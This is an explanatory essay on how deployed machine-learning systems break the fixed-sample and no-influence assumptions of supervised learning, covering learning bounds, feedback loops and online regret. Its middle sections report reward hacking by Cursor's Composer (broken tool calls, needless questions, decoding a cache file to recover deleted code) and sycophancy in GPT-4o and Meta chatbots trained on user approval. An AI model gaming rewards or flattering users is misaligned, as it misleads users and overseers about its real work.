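# Fixed training data and predictions without effects: two assumptions of supervised learning that fail in use

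## What does textbook supervised learning assume, and why?

In supervised learning, the most widespread form of machine learning, a program receives past cases with their correct answers and derives a rule for answering new ones. Spam filters, credit scores and programs that read medical scans are all made this way. The standard theory, which took shape in the 1960s, makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the training data are one fixed sample that the program did not help collect. The second is that the program's predictions do not affect the cases it will face later. Both assumptions suit a program that reads handwritten digits. They suit a bank less well, because it sees repayment only from the borrowers it approved, and a navigation service badly, because its forecasts send drivers onto other roads.

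### Labelled cases, loss and risk

In *Machine Learning*, Seldin (2026) introduces the subject with the example of a university that wants to predict from homework grades whether a student will pass the final exam. The grades are the features, the facts available when the program has to predict. The result, pass or fail, is the label. The training sample consists of last year's students, whose grades and results are both on record. A model is any rule that predicts a label from features, and here a threshold on the average grade would do.

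To compare models, the user has to decide how bad each mistake is. A loss function expresses this as a number for each pair of predicted and actual labels. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. Others use real costs. For a fire alarm, Seldin sets the loss from a missed fire at 3,000,000 Danish kroner, the value of the house, and the loss from a false alarm at 2,000 kroner, the cost of calling out the fire brigade.

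The risk of a model is the average loss it would suffer on a given distribution of cases. A distribution, written D, assigns a probability to every combination of features and label that could turn up. With θ standing for a model and (x, y) for a random case from D, the risk is

R(θ) = E[loss(θ; x, y)].

Nobody can compute this number directly, because D is unknown. What the university can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the n cases in its sample:

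R̂(θ) = (1/n) · Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest value of this second average. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) credit the idea to Bill Highleyman, a Bell Labs researcher who proposed it for pattern classification in his 1961 dissertation.

A model can have a low empirical risk and still predict poorly on new cases. Suppose a university has 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an odd or an even day. A model that can assign any answer to any ID can match all n students in the sample perfectly. But at least half the students are not in the sample, and for them its predictions are no better than chance. Seldin calculates that its risk is therefore at least 1/4, even though its empirical risk is 0.

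The usual safeguard is a held-out test set. The analyst sets aside part of the data, trains the model on the rest, and scores the finished model on the part set aside. Because the model did not depend on those cases, its average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its risk. Seldin warns that calling data a "test set" does not make the estimate unbiased. If an analyst compares two methods by their test scores and keeps the better one, the winner's score tends to be too optimistic, and an unbiased estimate requires new cases.

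### The two assumptions

Seldin describes the procedure as a protocol. The learner (the training program) gets a sample of n cases from D and returns a model. The model then predicts the hidden labels of new cases from the same D. The new cases don't affect the sample, and this one-way order contains two assumptions that are easy to confuse.

The fixed-sample assumption is that the learner receives one sample of size n, cannot obtain more cases, and has no effect on which cases or labels the sample contains. In the standard version, the cases are also independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution. Hardt and Recht illustrate this with a procedure that repeatedly picks a voter uniformly at random from the whole electorate.

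The no-influence assumption concerns how the model is judged. Risk is defined over a single distribution D, which stays the same whichever model the user deploys. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) refer to an "immutable data-generating process". Their framework replaces D with a function of the model, the distribution map D(θ). In the textbook case, that function is constant.

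Either assumption can fail without the other, as the exam example shows. Seldin mentions that the university might use the predictions to decide which students may sit the exam. Next year's records would then hold results only for the students who were allowed to sit it, so the fixed-sample assumption would fail even if no student behaved differently. If instead everyone sits the exam, but the university tells weaker students their predicted results and some of them study harder and pass, the records are complete but the predictions have changed the pass rate they were meant to forecast.

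Neither assumption limits the amount of data. Many theoretical results describe what happens as the number of cases, n, goes to infinity, but the cases are all drawn from one unchanging source. Hardt and Recht even analyse a learner that sees cases one at a time and adjusts itself after each, which much resembles learning during use. After n cases, its expected risk exceeds that of the best linear model by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n. But their proof assumes that each case is a fresh draw from the same distribution, regardless of the learner's current model. Online learning theory, which does not assume a common source, has to define success differently.

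### What the assumptions make provable

Together the assumptions support a guarantee that links the empirical risk, which an analyst can compute, to the risk, the quantity that matters. The simplest version covers a loss between 0 and 1 and a finite set H of models, which the analyst must fix before looking at the sample. The proof has four steps.

1. Take one model θ from H. Its losses on the n training cases are n random numbers between 0 and 1, and each has mean R(θ). *The no-influence assumption enters here:* the mean of a training loss equals the risk in use only if deploying θ leaves D as it was.

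2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers can stray from its mean. For any margin ε it gives P(|R̂(θ) − R(θ)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²). *The fixed-sample assumption enters here:* the inequality needs n independent cases, with n settled in advance and no case in the sample because of its outcome.

3. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So the probability that any model in H has a gap of ε or more is at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of models. The models may resemble each other as much as they like.

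4. Set that last expression equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every model in H satisfies

|R̂(θ) − R(θ)| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

Seldin proves the one-sided form, in which the 2 inside the logarithm disappears, and notes that the two-sided form follows in the same way.

For 1,000 models, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(40,000)/20,000), or about 0.023. With 95% confidence, the true error rate of every model is within this margin of its error rate on the sample, so a model that errs on 10% of the sample has a true error rate between 7.7% and 12.3%. It also follows that the model selected by empirical risk minimisation has a risk at most 0.046 above that of the best model in the set. This bound is two margins because the sample may understate the selected model's risk by one margin and overstate the best model's risk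 by another. A million models would raise the margin only to about 0.030, because the number of models enters through a logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The two assumptions fail in different ways. Without independence, the second step of the proof no longer holds. If the sample consists of one case copied 10,000 times, its average loss is as uncertain as the loss on a single observation. Seldin points out that under dependence the empirical risk may approach the true risk more slowly or never. If the model changes the distribution, the theorem remains true of the old D, but the user's losses now come from a new one. Checking the training sample would not reveal the problem, because nothing is wrong with the sample.

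This bound gives little direct help with a large neural network, because the training program picks the network from an effectively unlimited set. Theorists have replaced |H| with subtler measures of complexity, but Hardt and Recht judge many of the resulting bounds too weak for models with far more parameters than data points, and they say it is unsettled what makes such models generalise. The finite version does apply to held-out data. If an analyst compares 1,000 trained candidates on 10,000 held-out cases, the candidates are a finite set that was fixed before those cases were used.

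### Why theorists adopted them

Textbooks make these assumptions largely because they simplify proofs. Seldin quotes the statistician Herbert Robbins, who in 1952 gave two reasons why statistical theory had dealt only with samples of predetermined size and composition. The first was that researchers used to consult a statistician only after the experiment was over, if at all. The second was the difficulty of handling "anything but a fixed number of independent random variables". The proof above illustrates the second reason. Every line of it is short because the losses are independent and have the same mean.

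The problems that early researchers worked on also made the assumptions look harmless. According to Hardt and Recht, supervised learning is today's name for the pattern recognition of the 1960s, which grew out of machines such as Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 Perceptron. The Perceptron sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes, and an early theorem showed that if it fit its training images, it would also do well on new ones from the same distribution. A letter on a page does not change shape when a machine reads it, so researchers working on such images had little reason to ask how the machine's output would affect the next image.

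Economists had asked that question decades earlier. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would itself cause economic activity and so disturb what it forecast. He argued that this set social events apart from natural ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner find that the later debate in economics left almost no trace in the foundations of statistics and machine learning.

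Fixed data also let researchers compare their results. In 1959 Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs began scanning letters and digits from 50 writers, 1,800 characters in all, and Highleyman later mailed copies on punch cards to other laboratories. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, trained a method on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other ten and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow used the same split and cut the error to 41.7%, and a team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%. These error rates show progress only because the data stayed the same. Public benchmarks made such comparisons routine from the late 1980s, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, brought the practice into deep learning. A learner that gathered its own data, or altered the population it was to be tested on, could not have been compared in this way.

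Sometimes the people who built a benchmark had to make the training and test data follow the same distribution. The US standards agency NIST had collected handwritten digits for training from Census Bureau employees and digits for testing from high-school students. The researchers who made the MNIST benchmark from these digits mixed the two groups before splitting them again, so that the training and test sets came from the same mixture. This allowed a cleaner comparison of methods, but researchers could no longer use the benchmark to measure how well a model trained on the employees' digits recognized the students' digits.

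Later experience suggests that benchmarks rank models better than they predict accuracy. Hardt and Recht report that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, by the original procedure, every model they tried scored markedly lower on the new images. Models that had done better on the old test set still tended to do better on the new one. If photographs gathered by the same procedure differ enough to lower accuracy, the "same distribution" condition is hard to satisfy even where predictions affect nothing.

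### Where the assumptions are a fair approximation

Textbook authors state these assumptions openly. Seldin lists i.i.d. sampling and an unchanged source of new cases as "two key assumptions", tells readers that the results are invalid without them, and warns that a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* may do far worse on tweets. A later chapter says that the guarantees do not cover feedback loops: past data can predict congestion on a network link, but not once operators use the predictions to reroute traffic. Hardt and Recht acknowledge that learning theory, including their own chapter, will "largely ignore" the problems of sampling and changing populations. Recent work on feedback, including *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) and the Berkeley thesis *Prediction and Statistical Inference in Feedback Loops*, also presents a fixed distribution, or a fixed quantity to learn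 about a population, as the classical starting point.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024) go further in *We should avoid the assumption of data-generating probability distributions in social settings*. They deny that a true distribution exists behind social data and would have researchers reason directly about the relevant populations. Their objection concerns what D refers to and doesn't change the practical question, because a model can change who applies for a loan whether or not anyone describes the population of applicants by a distribution.

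The approximation is good for many tasks, such as reading digits and forecasting the weather. Seldin contrasts weather forecasting with spam filtering, since the weather is uncertain but not adversarial, whereas spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. Successive days of weather are hardly independent, so the example fits the no-influence assumption better than the i.i.d. one. An older example is the life table that the astronomer Edmond Halley published in 1693 from the records of Breslau, a town with a small, stable population and little migration. Halley used it to calculate what a life annuity, a yearly payment until death, should cost at each age. The table did not affect deaths in Breslau, but the price of an annuity might well affect who bought one, so it matters whether the population in question is the town or the customers.

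### Drift from outside and change that the model causes

Data in use often stop resembling the training data. Practitioners call any such difference distribution shift, and Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, counts it among the most common problems of models in production. Shifts are usually classified by what changed (covariate shift, for instance, is a change in the features) and not by why it changed, which is what matters for the no-influence assumption.

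Outside drift is change that would have happened anyway, such as a recession that raises defaults whichever credit model the bank runs. Model-caused change depends on the model in use. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a lender that finds that applicants in Oxfords tend to repay and applicants in sneakers tend to default, and starts to lend accordingly. Applicants who hear of the rule can buy Oxfords, and after that shoes no longer predict repayment. Both kinds of change break the textbook requirement that new cases come from the training distribution, but only model-caused change breaks the no-influence assumption. The way to tell them apart is to ask whether the data would have changed in the same way if the lender had deployed a different model, or none.

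Whether drift comes from outside or from the model itself affects how an analyst can compare models. If it comes from outside, recent data allow a fair comparison, because every candidate model would have faced the same cases. When the model causes the change, each candidate would produce different cases, so data gathered under one model can be misleading about another. A log of falling accuracy looks the same in both situations. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that model-caused change usually appears in practice as ordinary distribution shift, which analysts customarily address by retraining.

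How the data arrive is separate from whether predictions have effects, and every combination occurs in practice. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes effects by whom they change. Predictions may change the people in the sample, such as an app's existing users, the wider population of potential users, or both, and the three cases call for different bounds. The table gives an example of each combination of data source and effect, with the textbook case in the top left cell.

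| How the data arrive | Predictions do not affect outcomes | Predictions affect outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Once, as a fixed sample | Reading handwritten digits | A congestion forecast, fitted once, that operators use to reroute traffic |
| Continually | Weather forecasts refitted to each day's observations | Travel-time estimates refitted to traffic that earlier estimates redirected |
| Chosen by the learner | A program that picks which images a person should label next | A video service that learns from what it shows, where prominent display makes people watch |
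| Selected by decisions | A lender that sees repayment only on approved loans | The same lender, if it charges risky borrowers more and the higher payments cause defaults |

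## How do systems in use break the assumptions?

In the textbook protocol, training ends before use begins. Companies that run machine learning at scale usually work in a cycle instead. They serve a model to users, log what the users do, turn the logs into a training signal, update the model, then check and serve the new version. The 2021 Interconnects essay *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* argues that this cycle amounts to a slow form of reinforcement learning, even when the models are ordinary supervised ones. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, and the training program gives each action a numerical reward and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The model's actions determine which data are collected, so the model helps select its own training data.

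### One cycle at Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described its cycle in unusual detail. In August 2026 Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had bought it, and by the end of November the editor had been renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026). Two of Cursor's models learn from live users. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Composer is an agent that carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and changing code.

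Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day, and the log records whether the user accepted each suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training signal with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

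0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only in those cases. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

To update the model, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. Write r(s, a) for the reward of action a in situation s, and π_θ(a | s) for the probability that model θ takes that action. The direction in which to change θ to raise the average reward is

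E[ r(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ],

where the average runs over actions that the current model θ takes. Once the training program has changed θ, the old logs come from a different model and no longer give an unbiased estimate. Cursor therefore has to put each new version in front of users to get data for the next step. Rolling out a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collecting those data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

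The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming the number of requests was the same. The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

This design deliberately drops the fixed-sample assumption. When Tab showed no suggestion, we can't tell from the log whether the user would have accepted one. The no-influence assumption fails too, because accepted code becomes part of the file Tab uses to make its next prediction.

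A system at Tencent shows how a model's predictions can influence its own training labels. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records where the model suggested code, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats whatever code is then in that place as the correct answer. Training on these answers raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%. But suggestions accepted unchanged also count as correct answers, so when a programmer who would have written something different settles for the suggestion, the label agrees with the model.

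Composer's cycle is longer. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model first trains on simulated tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. Cursor then adds live training because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

In March 2026 one live cycle took about five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these sessions into rewards. The training program then adjusts the model's weights. Before release, the new checkpoint must pass a set of tests without significant regressions, including CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. These tasks are the same whichever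 checkpoint attempts them, as in textbook supervised learning.

Cursor also ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so the two smaller changes are hard to judge.

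Live data also have a practical drawback, which engineers from Cursor and its infrastructure supplier explain in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The training program can compare 16 or 128 attempts at a simulated task, but a real request allows only one, and a bad attempt spoils someone's work. The model must be good before live training can start, because people who dislike it stop using it and no longer supply feedback.

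### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Live training also taught Composer two unwanted habits. One involved tool calls, the commands the model issues to read a file or use the terminal.

1. Composer sometimes wrote a call that the software could not execute. Cursor's pipeline discarded those examples before training.
2. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, a valid attempt usually earned a negative reward. A broken call earned no penalty, because the example never reached the training program.
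3. Updates made the failed attempts less likely and left the broken calls alone. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so broken calls gained part of what the failed attempts lost.
4. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping such calls in the data as negative examples.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. On a task Composer solves 20% of the time, a valid attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a broken call. On a task it solves 90% of the time, a valid attempt earns 0.8 on average. The flaw therefore favoured broken calls only on hard tasks.

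The fixed-sample assumption failed here because Composer's own output determined which cases stayed in the sample. Such a flaw is hard to see from inside the pipeline, since average reward on the remaining examples can rise while users run into more failures.

The other habit was asking questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a possible penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, no matter how rarely the model edited. Jackson and colleagues report that editing rates would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

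Composer breaks both assumptions when it asks a needless question. The user answers the question instead of judging an edit, so the model's action changes what the user does next. The log therefore lacks the user's judgment of the edit that Composer would otherwise have made.

Such behaviour, which engineers call reward hacking (earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose), can also arise without live data. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a case from simulated training, with no user involved. Asked to rebuild a deleted feature, the model decoded a leftover cache file to recover a deleted function signature. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, since people who need working code will notice, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. That argument holds for code that fails to run, but it is less reassuring when users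 like what the model is doing wrong.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates with several reward signals, including ones for correctness and safety. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

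Before the update's release, offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared test material, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests also seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*) that these users were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good evaluation and A/B test results.

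The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version had a milder form of the same problem, but OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

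OpenAI's explanation became more detailed and more cautious within days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer account of 2 May gives an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination. They included the new rating signal, fresher data and better use of memory from earlier conversations. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal finding, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed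 remains unknown.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta did isolate a signal of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They used the Love reaction, a heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Users gave one to only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to that prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the moderate weight and by 28% at the high weight, compared with a chatbot trained without the signal.

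Helpfulness scores fell further at the higher weight, while safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights. The chatbots' tone became bubblier, and when optimised too much, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users had often attached hearts to replies that ended a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye was an easy way to collect them. Users also tended not to reward refusals, even appropriate ones. The experiment does not establish what happened inside GPT-4o, but it makes OpenAI's account of the ratings more plausible.

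At both companies, the ratings came only from people who chose to react to a deployed model's replies, so the sample was neither fixed nor independent of the model. The A/B tests, by contrast, gave each version to separate users and collected the data that resulted, which is the right way to compare models that influence people. OpenAI's test still didn't reveal the problem because it measured approval, and only in a small group.

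### The classification of feedback loops

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) provides terms for such cases. It divides automated decision-making into stages. A person comes from a population and has real characteristics, which the system has access to only through recorded features and, later, an outcome. A model trained on past features and outcomes makes a prediction, and a decision follows. The decision can then affect any of the earlier stages, which gives five kinds of feedback loop. The researchers checked this scheme against 24 papers, most of them about fairness. Their definitions also make it possible to sort the loops by textbook assumption, though they did not do so themselves.

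| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | Speech assistants understand non-native speakers poorly, and those speakers stop using them | No-influence |
| Individual | The person | A news service's recommendations shift a reader's political opinions | No-influence |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A borrower repays an approved loan and their credit score rises | No-influence |
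| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A hiring program learns only about the candidates it hired | Fixed-sample |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate, set because of predicted risk, makes default more likely | No-influence |

The four loops that break the no-influence assumption also break the fixed-sample assumption once someone retrains the model on the resulting data. New data alone do not make a loop. Pagan and colleagues regard a system as open, with a growing memory, if every case enters the training set regardless of the decision. Similarly, an effect on outcomes becomes a loop only if someone uses those outcomes again, for instance to retrain or test the model.

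Some loops have an adversarial form, in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision. A college applicant who studies and becomes better qualified creates an adversarial individual loop. One who only practises for the admission test creates an adversarial feature loop, because practice raises the score without making the applicant better qualified. Pagan and colleagues concede that the two are often hard to tell apart. Several loops can also run at once, and a lender can set off all five.

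Composer's broken tool calls are an ML model loop. So is predictive policing, where the police record crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol. Tencent's accepted suggestions form an outcome loop. The GPT-4o episode fits the scheme less well, because much of the trouble came from how OpenAI weighted its signals, a choice the scheme does not cover.

Different types of loop can have opposite effects. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a program that decided whether to recommend an item to each user. In the sampling version, people who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature version, the program at first underestimated one group's interest, but the loop corrected the error as new clicks came in.

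Predictions that change outcomes cause the most trouble for anyone who relies on logs. In the simulation, a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20%, and withholding it lowered the chance by as much. The retrained model learned to predict clicks, but its estimates of people's real interest ended up about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. All these results depend on rules chosen for the simulation, so they show what can happen, not how often.

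### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast video recommendations with traffic forecasts. A service that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, the prediction is self-negating because drivers switch to that road and congest it.

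The two effects distort measured accuracy in opposite directions. Suppose 30% of visitors click a certain video at the top of the page and 10% click it further down. A system that forecasts 30% places the video at the top, and one that forecasts 10% places it further down, so either forecast matches the logged click rate. The log contains no evidence that the other forecast would also have come true. Suppose instead that a service forecasts a 20-minute bridge crossing, and so many drivers switch to the bridge that the crossing takes 30 minutes. The log records a ten-minute error, even if the forecast would have been exactly right had nobody seen it.

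A self-negating prediction can be what its user wants. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a hospital that follows up with patients who have a high predicted risk of readmission, which prevents some readmissions. Pagan and colleagues note that a self-reinforcing loop can level off and a self-counteracting loop can oscillate, so the direction of the effect does not determine whether a system stabilizes.

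## What changes when data keep arriving?

Cursor's models learn from cases that did not exist when their training began. Online learning is the theory for this situation. (The word "online" means that cases arrive one after another and has nothing to do with the internet.) Dekel and Dvijotham (2011), in *Online to Batch Conversion*, describe the data as a stream from an arbitrary source. In each round t, from 1 to T:

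1. The learner receives the features xₜ and predicts the label with its current model θₜ.
2. It then observes the true label yₜ and suffers the loss for its prediction.
3. It uses the new case to update the model to θₜ₊₁.

The data may come from a fixed distribution, a changing one, or an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm and picks examples to defeat it. Theorists call the source the adversary in all three cases because their guarantees must hold even in the worst one.

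### Regret

Risk is an average over a distribution, so it has no meaning if there is no distribution. Online learning replaces it with regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight:

Regret = Σ loss(θₜ; xₜ, yₜ) − min over θ of Σ loss(θ; xₜ, yₜ).

The learner succeeds if regret grows more slowly than T, because its average loss then approaches that of the best fixed model. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea of regret to a 1951 article by the statistician Leonard Savage.

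Regret bounds can hold without any assumptions about the data because the learner and its benchmark face the same sequence. If the labels are coin flips, the learner is wrong about half the time, but so is every fixed model. Low regret therefore means that the learner makes not many more mistakes than the best fixed model would have made, even if both make many.

Orabona's first example is a guessing game. In each round an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the loss is the squared difference. The learner guesses the average of the past numbers. Its regret after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T, or about 41 after 10,000 rounds, even if the opponent sees each guess before picking. The strategy works even when future numbers don't resemble past ones, because one more number can move the average of t numbers only by an amount proportional to 1/t, so the learner's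 guess stays close to the best guess in hindsight.

Copying whatever has worked best so far, which theorists call following the leader, can fail badly when the learner must choose among separate options. Suppose there are two forecasters, whose losses in the first round are 0.5 and 0. In each later round, the forecaster with the lower total loss so far loses 1 and the other loses 0. The lead then changes every round, so a learner that follows the leader loses 1 in every round after the first, while each forecaster does so in only about half of them.

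### Exponential weights

The remedy is to choose at random and shift the probabilities gradually. Let there be N experts, which can be models, people or fixed rules, with losses between 0 and 1. If Lₜ₋₁(i) is the total loss of expert i before round t, the learner follows that expert with probability

pₜ(i) = exp(−η·Lₜ₋₁(i)) / Σⱼ exp(−η·Lₜ₋₁(j)).

The learning rate η determines how quickly an expert loses weight. A very large η amounts to following the leader, and a very small one to ignoring the record. Seldin attributes this algorithm, exponential weights or Hedge, to Vovk and to Littlestone and Warmuth. With η = √(8 ln N / T), its expected regret is at most

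√(T ln N / 2).

*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the algorithm's small regret perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning. The proof tracks the total weight Wₜ = Σᵢ exp(−η·Lₜ(i)), which starts at N.

1. The total weight is at least the weight of the best expert, so W_T ≥ exp(−η·L*), where L* is that expert's total loss.
2. Let mₜ be the learner's expected loss in round t. The round multiplies the total weight by Σᵢ pₜ(i)·exp(−η·ℓₜ(i)), where ℓₜ(i) is the loss of expert i. Hoeffding's lemma, a bound on such averages, limits this factor to exp(−η·mₜ + η²/8).
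3. Multiplying the factors for all rounds gives W_T ≤ N·exp(−η·Σmₜ + η²T/8).
4. Combining the two bounds on W_T and taking logarithms gives Σmₜ − L* ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8. The stated η makes the two terms equal, and their sum is √(T ln N / 2).

The only randomness in this argument is the learner's draw. The opponent may know the probabilities but must set the losses before the learner draws, so the trick against following the leader no longer works.

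With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is √(10,000 × 6.91 / 2), or about 186 extra errors in total and 0.019 per round. If the best expert makes 4,000 errors, the learner should expect to make at most 4,186. The learning rate is about 0.074, so an expert ten errors behind the leader has about half the leader's weight, and an expert 100 errors behind has about 1/1,700 of the leader's weight.

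No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Seldin considers experts whose losses are fair coin flips. Any learner's expected loss is then T/2, but the luckiest of the N experts does better by about √(T ln N / 2) when N and T are large. Choosing a fixed η requires knowing T in advance. Letting η shrink as the rounds pass removes this requirement but raises the bound by a factor of √2, to about 263 in the example. The algorithm also needs every expert's loss, including the losses of experts it did not follow. A spam filter that gets feedback only on mail reaching the inbox does not have all of these losses.

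### Recovering the textbook guarantee

If the data do come from one distribution, low regret implies low risk. This argument, called online-to-batch conversion, starts by feeding an i.i.d. sample to an online learner one case at a time. Model θₜ depends only on the first t − 1 cases, so case t is new to it, and its expected loss on that case is exactly its risk R(θₜ). The learner's average loss is therefore, in expectation, the average risk of the models it used. Regret limits how far that loss can exceed the loss of the best fixed model, which gives

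expected average of R(θ₁), …, R(θ_T) ≤ min R(θ) + (regret bound) / T.

An analyst who wants a single model can pick one of the T models at random or, if the loss is convex in the parameters, average their parameters.

For 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, the expected risk is within 0.019 of the best model's. The textbook bound for empirical risk minimisation was 0.046, but it held with 95% confidence, not just on average. Orabona's bound at the same confidence adds 2√(2 ln(2/δ) / T), or 0.054, for a total of 0.073. Its constants are worse, but both bounds depend on the numbers of cases and models in much the same way.

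Orabona uses such results to argue against the belief that algorithms built for an adversary must do poorly on random data. He writes that online algorithms can recover virtually any optimal guarantee for offline optimisation. However, *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) states that the conversion adds a factor of log(n) for its method, which Mourtada and Gaïffas have proved suboptimal. The conversion also needs both textbook assumptions.

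### When the target moves

The best fixed model is a poor benchmark if one model suits the first half of the year and another the second. Dynamic regret lets the comparator change, so the learner competes with a sequence u₁, …, u_T:

Dynamic regret = Σ loss(θₜ; xₜ, yₜ) − Σ loss(uₜ; xₜ, yₜ).

Without a limit on how much the comparator changes, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. When the labels are coin flips, for example, a comparator that may switch every round between "always heads" and "always tails" never errs, while any learner errs half the time on average. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) notes that such a guarantee is impossible in general, so researchers state bounds in terms of how much the comparator moves. The usual measure is path length, P = Σ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖, the total distance the comparator uₜ travels.

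Online gradient descent shows what the learner has to trade off. After each case, it moves the model's parameters a step in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that case. Let D be the largest distance between two allowed models, G the largest slope of the loss, and η now the step size. For convex losses, Orabona gives the bound

(D² + 2DP) / (2η) + ηG²T / 2.

Larger steps reduce the first term, because the model follows a changing target more quickly, but increase the second, because the model also reacts more to each individual case. The step size sets how quickly old data lose their influence.

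With a feasible set of diameter D = 1, gradients of norm at most G = 1, and T = 10,000 rounds, the best step size for a target that never moves is 0.01, which gives a regret bound of 100. If the target travels a distance of P = 10, the same step size gives a bound of 1,100, while a step size of 0.046 gives 458. The path length P isn't known in advance, but the learner can run ten copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and combine them by exponential weights. Up to slowly growing factors, this combination does as well as the best step size and matches the lower bound of order √(T(1 + P)) cited in *Dynamic Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2020).

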